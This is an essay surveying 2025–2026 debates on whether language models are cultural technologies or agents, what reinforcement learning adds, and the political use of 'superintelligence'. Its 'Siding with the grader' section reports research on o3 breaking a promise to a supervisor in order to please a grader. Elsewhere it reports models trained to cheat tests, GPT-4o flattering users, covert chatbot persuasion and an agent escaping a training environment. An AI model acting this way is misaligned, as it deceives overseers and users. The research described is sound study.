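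A language model is a coarse-graining of its training text, and it also connects its users to the people who wrote that text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants, writers of job-hunting guides, and workers who rated the model's answers. Engineers with access to the model and its training data can partly trace which documents influenced a reply. The user sees only the chatbot, and the earlier applicants don't know that they helped, even though some of them may be competing for the same job. Farrell and colleagues compare the resulting conflict over money to the old one between writers and publishers, in which each side needs the other but the distributor wants to get the information cheaply.

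### An unusual claim

Training rewards a model for doing well on average, so the model tends to do best on common cases and worst on rare ones. Suppose an office has decided 10,000 claims for unemployment benefit, and in 500 of them the employer had no record of the job. Of those 500 claimants, 490 had never done the work, and ten had done it but their records had disappeared. A program that refuses every claim without a record and gets all the others right is correct 99.9% of the time, but it wrongly refuses all ten people whose records disappeared.

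Now suppose a woman applies whose employer's office has burned down. The program gives her claim a 2% chance of being valid and refuses it. An official reading the file might ask for her bank statements instead, and might decide to accept bank statements from then on. According to earlier work that Farrell and Shalizi cite, officials use an odd case to refine their understanding of a policy, while a program applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with great confidence. The office handling the claims saves time and most claimants get their money sooner, so the woman bears nearly all the harm. If nobody corrects the refusal, her claim is recorded as invalid, and the next version of the program will learn from it.

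A current language model wouldn't be as crude as this program. It could read the woman's letter, and its training text contains plenty about fires, lost papers and other kinds of evidence. It has probably processed more strange cases than any official meets in a career. Farrell and Shalizi reply that the same trade-off applies to language models and their successors. They are probably right that some cases will always be handled worse. But bureaucracies are notorious for mishandling unusual claims, and someone would have to compare the two to know whether a model would handle the woman's claim worse than an overworked official.

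Their point about goals doesn't depend on how accurate the model is. A benefit office tries to pay quickly, prevent fraud and spare people hardship, but there is no correct number of wrongful refusals to accept for each fraud prevented. People have to settle that politically, and officials keep settling it in small ways as they work. A better model can give them more information about the consequences of each choice, but they still have to decide which consequences to accept.

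Officials will also adapt. If senior officials judge their juniors by model-written reports, the juniors can write internal documents with the model in mind, much as provincial officials in China have manipulated growth statistics. Farrell and Shalizi's "hesitant bet" is that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than enthusiasts hope or critics fear.

### Normal technology

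The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, a month after the *Science* article. People often mention the two works together. Both reject superintelligence as the starting point and look to earlier technologies for guidance. But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly make claims about speed and control, as Farrell explains in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in his newsletter Programmable Mutter.

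They expect people to take a long time to learn to use AI well, as happened with electricity and computers. Air traffic control still relies partly on mid-20th-century technology because reorganizing the work around anything new is so hard. A better model doesn't remove such bottlenecks, so they don't expect self-improving AI to leave everyone else far behind. They also doubt that AI could outmanoeuvre people by calculating further ahead. They argue that forecasting isn't like chess, and that trained teams with fairly simple tools can already forecast almost as accurately as possible.

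Farrell agrees that adoption is slow, but attributes this to fights over who will benefit from each change. He and Shalizi think something like the Singularity, which Vinge had placed in the future, began with the Industrial Revolution. They also think people have lived among shoggoths for centuries in the form of markets and bureaucracies, which are huge, inhuman systems that process information without regard for the people they harm.

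If AI transformed most workplaces within five years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been badly wrong, but that would not refute the social-technology view, which implies little about speed. The recent results in mathematics hardly test the claim about bottlenecks, because mathematics has so few. The Lean and Mathlib communities could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, and no hospital or airport had to change how it works. The results count more against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as Underwood reports it, that AI is unlikely to far exceed human ability across a wide range of tasks. Mathematics is only one kind of task, but five years ago few people would have expected it to be an early exception.

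### Systems that act for hours

In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that models "simply sample and generate text and images". But a year later, Avigad wrote in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) that AI could prove research-level theorems. Other systems work on software for hours at a time. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would take more than transmitting what people had already written, because nobody had written down a proof before 2026.

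Language models' reliance on human writing is not enough to make them a cultural technology, because people rely on it too. Defenders of the label can still cite the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), which quotes Tao as crediting AI's success to the mature theories and textbooks of mathematics, but mathematicians owe their success to the same books.

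A better defence of Gopnik's argument is that models don't learn directly from contact with physical reality. Farrell makes this point in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, another Programmable Mutter essay, and considers learning from such contact the most important source of useful innovation. Mathematics needs such contact less than any other science. Lean can check whether a system's proof works, but finding out whether a ruler will go through a cucumber requires a physical test.

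The claim that models aren't agents is harder to defend. Shalizi states it most bluntly, writing that models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, not even the sort of goal a thermostat has. Telling a model to be an agent, he says, only makes it produce the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent. This is a reasonable account of a model on its own, but a harness can run that text as commands. The model writes a program, the harness runs the tests, and the model changes the program when tests fail, until they all pass. A thermostat also compares a reading with a target and acts on the difference, so the model and harness together have at least the sort of goal a thermostat has.

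Such a system also meets about half of the conditions in the *Science* article. It acts on a world, if a computer's files count as one, and it changes its plan when evidence contradicts it. But its weights stay fixed while it works, so it keeps what it learned only if it saves notes, and its main goal comes from the user.

The 2025 paper had already accepted that nothing in principle prevents an artificial system from having the abilities of an agent, since human brains have them. It denied only that large models have them now or will in the immediate future. In 2026 Farrell and Shalizi added that even something close to human-level general intelligence would have to simplify the world and so lose information. That is true, but people are agents and they simplify too, so this reply supports the claim about social effects but not the claim about agency.

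The claim about social effects would hold even if AI systems were agents. Shalizi himself retells a story about Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who in January 1956 had written a program for proving theorems in logic but had no computer to run it on. They gave index cards to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students, who each acted as one part of the program, and the group proved the theorems. Each person was an agent, and together they were also an information-processing system. The same is true of any bureaucracy. If an AI agent spent three hours investigating the woman's benefit claim, people could still ask what it had overlooked, who would bear the consequences of its mistakes and whose writing it had learned from.

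For the same reason, "category error" is too strong. Calling a language model an agent would be a category error only if nothing could be both an agent and part of a social technology, but officials are both. The social effects of language models are worth studying, but they can't show that a model isn't an agent. Whether it is one depends on what the system does and how engineers build it, and the answer can change from year to year.

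James Evans, the sociologist among the four, has since moved furthest from the *Science* article, which treated the model as comparable to a bureaucracy. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) still describes every parameter of a language model as a "compressed residue of communicative exchange", but it treats AI agents more like a bureaucracy's staff. It describes billions of agents that copy themselves, divide up tasks and argue. It reports that models rewarded only for correct answers began to hold something like debates in their written reasoning, and that amplifying these debates improved accuracy. The paper proposes governing AI agents through institutions modelled on courts and markets, in which the role matters more than who fills it.

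In October 2026, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans held both positions in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*. They call AI a distinct cultural and social technology, and also "a new actor" that is rewriting the culture it describes. They think this creates a problem for researchers who use models to measure a culture. The models describe its present state more and more precisely but forecast its future less well, because the same technology now produces part of what people read and discuss.

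## 2025–2026: Systems that learn from results as well as from people

Gopnik claims that language models copy well but cannot discover anything. That claim fits pretraining better than it fits reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which rewards any correct result, even one that nobody has written down. So people who think human text limits these systems have to explain what happens when training stops depending on that text.

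### Attempt, check, reward, update

One round of this training goes as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. A program checks each solution, for example against an answer key.
3. A correct solution earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group. It then adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the solutions that did better than average, and less likely to write the others.

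In a common version, solution *i* gets the score Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ, where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose two of the eight solutions are correct. The average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. When successes are rare, each one therefore changes the model more than a failure does.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problem, though it most needs to learn from the hardest problems.

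In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how well the method could work without human demonstrations. It trained a base model directly on checkable problems, with a small extra reward for formatting the answer correctly, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers to each question, the score was 86.7%. These results surprised many people at the time.

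R1-Zero's written reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to go back and check its own steps. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, which few human authors do. These changes look like a move away from imitation, although the base model may already have learned to check steps from its training data, which had many worked solutions, including some where the writer notices a mistake.

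### One try and a hundred tries

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. The researchers gave base models and their trained versions many tries at each problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded.

A small example shows why the number of tries matters. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* on each try has probability 1 − (1 − p)^k of solving it at least once in *k* tries. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per try on every problem in a test, and training raises that chance to 90% on half the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

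| | Solved in one try | Solved within 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 99.4% |
| Trained model | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times better on one try, but the base model overtakes it at the fourteenth.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its trained version. They also found that during one training run, success on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 tries fell.

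Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 school problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave low perplexity to the trained model's solutions, so it could easily have written them itself, though this check used only two problems. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can solve. In their experiments, imitating a stronger model's solutions raised that limit, but learning from results didn't.

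*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result. After training, a small model solved 29 school mathematics problems that the base model had got wrong when it gave its most likely answer. With 64 tries at each problem, the base model also solved all 29. But 23.5% of its single tries were already correct, so these problems were not far beyond its ability.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is the base model's ability, not people's. A base model might write a result new to mathematics once in a thousand tries, and training it to do so every time would be very valuable. The limit is also a matter of degree because, as they acknowledge, even random tokens would include the right answer given an astronomical number of tries.

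Reliability can also determine whether a model succeeds at a long task. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and attempt a proof that needs 100 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof 0.6% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time.

### What longer training added

The first replies to Yue and colleagues came from researchers who trained for longer. A team at Nvidia had trained a model for thousands of steps in a project called ProRL, and reported new abilities on puzzles that the base model did badly at. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that ProRL's gains levelled off after about 3,000 steps with 16 tries per problem, and that the model started to improve again when the number of tries was raised to 512. So some of the apparent limits came from too little exploration,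 although a higher score doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to do something its base model couldn't.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest case of a new ability. The researchers adapted a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have read the solutions. A small Qwen model failed to solve any puzzles of one kind, even with 128 tries at each.

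Ordinary training failed too, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test case a factory passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

It's hard to describe this as making an existing ability more reliable. Failing 128 times doesn't prove the chance of success was zero, but by that standard no finite number of failures would count as a lack of ability. In other tests, which involved predicting the path of a bouncing ball, the training carried over to harder versions and to combinations of familiar problems, but it carried over badly to problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of solution.

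Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, explain why the studies disagree. They controlled everything their small models read, which nobody can do with a commercial model. In pretraining, the models saw arithmetic problems with two to ten steps. Reinforcement learning made them more reliable on such problems but didn't increase the number they could solve when given 128 tries at each. Training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the models could only just solve, also made them better at problems with 15 to 20. In another experiment, the problems had an unfamiliar setting, and reinforcement learning helped only if that setting had made up at least about 1% of the pretraining text.

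New abilities can also go unnoticed because the model loses old ones. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that training made some unsolvable problems solvable but made a larger number of solvable ones unsolvable. A model that succeeds once in eight tries is almost certain to succeed within 256, so further training on that problem can hardly improve its 256-try score, but it can make the model's solutions more alike, which hurts performance on other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, success on one try rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

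Teachers can supply the first successes that a model is missing. Cai and colleagues chose 20 problems at the edge of a model's ability, showed it worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the average success rate within 256 tries was 9.8 points higher than the base models', whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. The gain needed both imitation and reward, so it doesn't refute the narrower claim in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) that, without outside help, ordinary reinforcement learning mainly reweights what the base model would already write.

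Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, has since questioned the original evidence. Base models tend to write longer solutions, so a length limit cuts off more of their solutions before they reach an answer. The curves that seemed to cross were also often too uncertain to show a real crossing. Of nine public models that Yang retested at the usual length limits, only one narrowly showed a real crossing, and that result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

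When the models could write longer answers and were tested on 1,060 new competition problems, two small trained models did fall behind their base model, after about 10 to 60 tries per problem. Two larger ones showed no clear loss. Yang traced the losses to the 2% or 3% of problems on which training had made the model settle on one wrong answer. For example, a base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Giving a trained model the beginning of a correct solution usually did not help it solve problems like the second.

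On this evidence, ordinary training of small models mostly makes them more reliable, though they lose the ability to solve a few problems they once could. Training can add ability when something, such as partial credit or a teacher, gives the model a first success to build on. It is unclear whether the same holds for the largest commercial models. The performance gap between GPT-4o and o3, which have nearly the same log loss, doesn't settle the question, because most benchmarks don't give a model hundreds of tries.

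### The era of experience

Some researchers think that starting from human text was the wrong choice. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, set out an alternative in their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They argued that developers had nearly used up the best human text, and that important new knowledge lies outside it.

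The agents Silver and Sutton proposed would learn from one stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of from separate short conversations. They would act in the world and learn from measurable results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. A human rater has to guess how a cake recipe will turn out unless someone bakes the cake. Silver and Sutton also expected such agents to reason in ways that people don't. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million of its own.

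That September, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said more bluntly that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, but don't have one themselves. In his view, they can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Sutton considers achieving goals the essence of intelligence, and he doesn't count predicting the next token as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. He argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, so nothing can show whether the model's knowledge is correct.

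Patel, a podcaster, replied that imitation can be a starting point, because a model that has learned reasonable approaches from people will sometimes get an answer right, and developers can then train it on its own results. He said the models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he thought mathematics was a special case because a machine can calculate the consequences of a mathematical step, while it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

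The way reinforcement learning works supports Patel. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct proof, so it would get no rewards to learn from. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner. R1-Zero's starting point, DeepSeek's base model, already answered 15.6% of the competition questions correctly, so it had some successes to learn from.

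Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge is harmless in principle but has always gone badly in practice. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" had already argued that methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. He suspects that researchers become attached to the human knowledge and stop looking further. Systems can get stuck too, as Yang's models did on a wrong answer, though in that case the reward training was the cause.

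They also disagreed about children. Patel said children imitate adults, and that nobody could work out how to hunt seals in the Arctic without copying their elders. Sutton saw infants waving their hands and trying things out, and said animals have no basic learning process called imitation. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Sutton is right that nobody shows a baby which muscles to move. But he goes too far in treating imitation as a small addition to more basic kinds of learning, since children copy even the useless steps of a demonstration, and passing on skills is a large part of what distinguishes people from squirrels.

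By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", which is close to what Patel had proposed. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining. They mainly object that developers then freeze the weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from the people it talks to. The interviewers point out that a chatbot can remember things about its user, but Sutton says that isn't enough, because forming new concepts requires changing the weights.

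Simply updating the weights after every conversation doesn't work, because each new example damages what the network already knows. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most of them barely change, and by continually adding new random units to try out. He and Javed hope to show within a couple of years that this works.

Sutton also calls it a big mistake to train on synthetic data, meaning data that programs generate. He argues that the world is far more complicated than any simulator, and that people have to decide what to simulate. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes. Someone would have to understand the problem before they could generate the right synthetic data, whereas the drone could learn by flying. One interviewer replied that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulators. Javed answered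 that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators by comparing them with real roads. The argument is good for drones and cars but weaker for mathematics.

### Ghosts instead of animals

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the 2025 interview by saying that Sutton wants to build animals, while the AI companies are summoning ghosts, by which he means imperfect copies of humanity distilled from its documents. He also noted that animals don't start from nothing. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has prepared its brain. Karpathy sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, so he agrees with Patel about starting points, but he also agrees with Sutton that the result is nothing like an animal.

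In a later post, Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, explained the difference by the pressures that shape each kind of intelligence:

| Animals | Language models |
|---|---|
| Keeping a body alive in a dangerous world | Predicting human text, which supplies most of the training signal |
| Natural selection, which favours fear, anger and the pursuit of power and status | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems, which favours guessing what a task rewards |
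| Living among others, which favours reading minds and forming alliances | Tests on large numbers of users, which favour answers that please the average user |
| Many different tasks, where failing at one can mean death | Many different tasks, where failing at one costs little |

This list is more useful than the word "ghost" because it leads to predictions. If a model's rewards come from a grader, it should learn to work out what the grader rewards, even when nobody has told it. If companies keep the versions that users like best, models should learn to flatter them. And a model should be very good at the kinds of task that developers train it on and oddly bad at others, as GPT-6 Astra is at reading flags. Nothing forces a model to be competent at everything, whereas a squirrel has to judge distances well to survive.

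Karpathy's prediction about uneven skill differs from what the other framings suggest. In his view, a model can stay weak at a task that people find easy and the training text covers, until developers start to reward getting it right. His example is counting the letters in "strawberry".

Flattery is weaker evidence for his account, because he already knew about it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o praise users for almost anything, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

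### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) provides a newer test, of the prediction about guessing. The researchers examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it believed the grader would reward. These are usually the same, so the model's behaviour doesn't show which one it is following.

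Simply telling the model what the grader wants doesn't work well, because it may recognise a test. In one such trial, a model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, about an imaginary world. In it, for instance, OpenAI's grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones.
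2. They trained a copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted the quotation marks.

If the two copies differ in the direction the grader supposedly prefers, the grader has more influence than the users. The documents described only what each side wanted, so the model had no AI behaviour to imitate.

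The grader's influence, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew from early to late training. Little changed in comparisons that left the grader out, such as users against OpenAI's leadership. Pretraining can't explain the increase, because all four versions had the same pretraining. Højmark and colleagues also found that later versions being better at absorbing the documents didn't account for it.

In a task with a more serious conflict, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it can finish the work only by breaking the promise. After reading documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time. With the two preferences swapped, the rate was 9%. For an early version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any documents,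 so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader rewards honesty.

This supports Karpathy's prediction fairly well, though all the evidence about o3 comes from a single run. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was smaller and uncertain. The tasks were also mostly short, and the released o3 had further training. Results from models that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests also support the prediction. In one of these models, the grader's average influence on a choice of coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

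People who see the assistant as a character learned in pretraining can accept these results too. They can say that the rewards selected a character who tries to satisfy the grader, much as training on insecure code selected a malicious one. But that describes the outcome after the fact, whereas Karpathy's list lets us predict the kind of character.

The results count against Sutton's claim that language models have no goals. A system that keeps or breaks a promise depending on what it predicts the grader will reward has something very like a goal, acquired by the method he recommends. Replacing raters with measured results, as he and Silver propose, would not remove the difficulty, because a system rewarded for a lower reading on a heart-rate monitor can earn that reward by improving the user's health or by tampering with the monitor.

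## 2026: Superintelligence as a name for existing systems

A system that learns from results can become better than the people it first learned from, as DeepMind's programs did in Go. For decades, writers used "superintelligence", or a similar word, for a future machine that would surpass people at nearly everything. In September 2026 the president of the United States started using the word "superintelligence" for existing AI systems.

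### Bostrom's definition

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which developed the ideas of Good and Vinge. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this definition, under which a mind is a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds" human mental performance "in virtually all domains of interest". This excludes a chess program, because chess is only one domain, and a system that is only slightly better than people at everything. The definition doesn't specify how the system works or whether it is conscious.

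Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do about a thousand years of thinking in one working day.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group of people. This works best on problems that they can divide into parts.
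- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than other animals. A million chimpanzees with a million years to work on it would not prove a theorem.

Bostrom thought the distinction might not matter much in the long run, because any of the three could develop the technology to create the other two.

He also distinguished between matching one person, which a machine might do first, and matching the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He kept the term "strong superintelligence" for a level vastly above that. The difference between one person and all of humanity matters in mathematics, because an open problem is by definition one that humanity has not yet solved.

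### A country of geniuses

In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a system that would combine all three forms. He called it "powerful AI" and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which is the quality form. Millions of copies could run separately or together, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

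If a million copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do as much thinking in a day as ten million people who never slept. But Amodei didn't expect science to speed up nearly that much, because cells take time to grow, experiments need equipment, and clinical trials need patients and permission. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up.

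So Amodei thought the main limits would be outside the system, in laboratories, laws and the physical world. The phrase "country of geniuses" encourages people to overlook limits inside the system. For example, GPT-6 Astra could not tell whether two more books would fit on a shelf, which human geniuses can usually do.

### From a forecast to a label

Companies began using "superintelligence" in names before governments did. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Microsoft set up a "superintelligence team" to pursue what it calls "humanist superintelligence", Meta renamed its AI research arm, and former OpenAI staff started "safe superintelligence" ventures. These names describe what the companies hope to build.

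In November 2025, OpenAI still distinguished existing AI from superintelligence. Its *AI progress and recommendations* described two schools of thought, one that sees AI as "normal technology" and one that expects superintelligence. OpenAI put AI at around the current level of ability in the first category, and wanted most developers to face few additional rules.

On 22 September 2026, Donald Trump dropped the distinction between AI and superintelligence. He told the UN General Assembly that American documents would change to "super intelligence", which he called "the much more accurate term", and that he hoped the world's would too (Reuters, *Trump says US will henceforth call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). His reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).

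Taken literally, the new rule would apply the name "superintelligence" to any spam filter that a US document calls artificial intelligence. The name is a good example of what McDermott called a wishful mnemonic, since every system gets it regardless of what the system can do.

Trump also told the delegates that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", rejected global control of the technology and again called warnings about it a hoax. Calling existing systems superintelligent made the hoax claim easier to believe. The warnings are mostly about systems far more capable than today's, but if today's systems are already superintelligent and the world hasn't ended, the warnings seem wrong.

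Twelve days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission will lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*), a goal that would make just as much sense under the old name.

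On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". They describe superintelligence as still ahead. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Passing each limit would require showing that the safeguards were good enough.

In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and a lab could fail that test. But in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company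 that ignored it. She also reports OpenAI's claim that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. That is evidence that the company will sometimes stop, though the company itself chose when.

These examples involve three different uses of the word:

- As a threshold, "superintelligence" means a system that meets a definition such as Bostrom's. People can disagree about borderline cases, but evidence can settle the clear ones.
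- As a direction, it means AI moving further and further beyond people. Altman and Brockman's evolving limits treat it this way. This use requires some measure of how far AI has moved.
- As a label, it names a team, a company or a policy. No test result can show that a label is false.

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". But perplexity is an odd way to compare models with people, since even a small version of GPT-3 already predicted text better than people did.

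Only the first use makes a claim that late 2026's test results can check.

### Results that favour the name

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence that AI can do something beyond any person's ability. Mathematicians had failed to prove it for more than 160 years, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. On this one problem, AI therefore met Bostrom's harder standard of outperforming all of humanity.

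The proof is also clearly correct. Rubinstein (2026) reports his own check at the University of Waterloo in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separate from the check by the Lean and Mathlib communities. All 175,187 files compiled. A second proof checker, written independently of Lean's own, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on.

The proof's length is a sign of superhuman speed. Someone who wrote 100 finished lines of Lean every day would need about 466 years to write 17 million. The proof's quality is harder to judge because people don't yet understand it well. According to Torres, Alpöge released only the code, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Mathematicians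 may eventually find that the proof contains a few deep ideas, or that it is an enormous number of routine steps.

Alpöge steered the search, so it is also hard to say whether Claude exceeded people by itself or only together with him. Vinge would have counted a person working closely with a computer as one possible route to superhuman intelligence. OpenAI's results from October are better evidence of what a model can do alone. Torres mentions that the company released 377 of them, most from a single prompt.

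ARC-AGI-3 instead tests the ability to learn an unfamiliar game. The player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reports.

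This is very fast progress on a test designed to resist memorization. But people can already solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so a perfect score shows only that a system has caught up with them. Like Turing's imitation game, the test can't measure how far a system has surpassed people.

Tests of persuasion can show whether AI "greatly exceeds" human performance, because they compare AI with experts on a scale that has no ceiling at the human level. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is a reasonable example of "greatly exceeds".

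That skill has limits too. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had a chatbot covertly argue against users' opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Across 3,160 people, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. So the models seem to be superhuman at making a case to someone who is listening, which is less alarming than the ability to change people's minds without their noticing.

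### Results that count against it

*Humanity's First Exam* argues that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. It tests reliability on 544 questions that people find easy. The best models' scores fell from about 97% on a single try to about 86% when they had to be right consistently.

A rough calculation suggests that the best models' mistakes cluster on particular questions. If a model got 97% of single tries right and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all eight tries right, two at each of four variants of a question, only 78% of the time. The best models did better than that. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. This fits Elorian's results with flags and bookshelves. These models apparently have a specific weakness in visual perception, more than a general tendency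 to make mistakes.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work instead of on questions, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

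On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a weakness in a system meant to improve its successors. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor.

Epoch's standard was a competent employee, far below a Nobel laureate, though Epoch is only one organization and other employers might be less demanding. Together with the results on pictures, this shows that no existing system greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, so calling today's AI "super intelligence" is inaccurate by Bostrom's definition.

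### Whether intelligence has a scale

Some critics think the definition itself is mistaken. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He asks readers to rank a squirrel, an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale by intelligence, but nobody knows how to do this. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but is much worse than people at nearly everything else.

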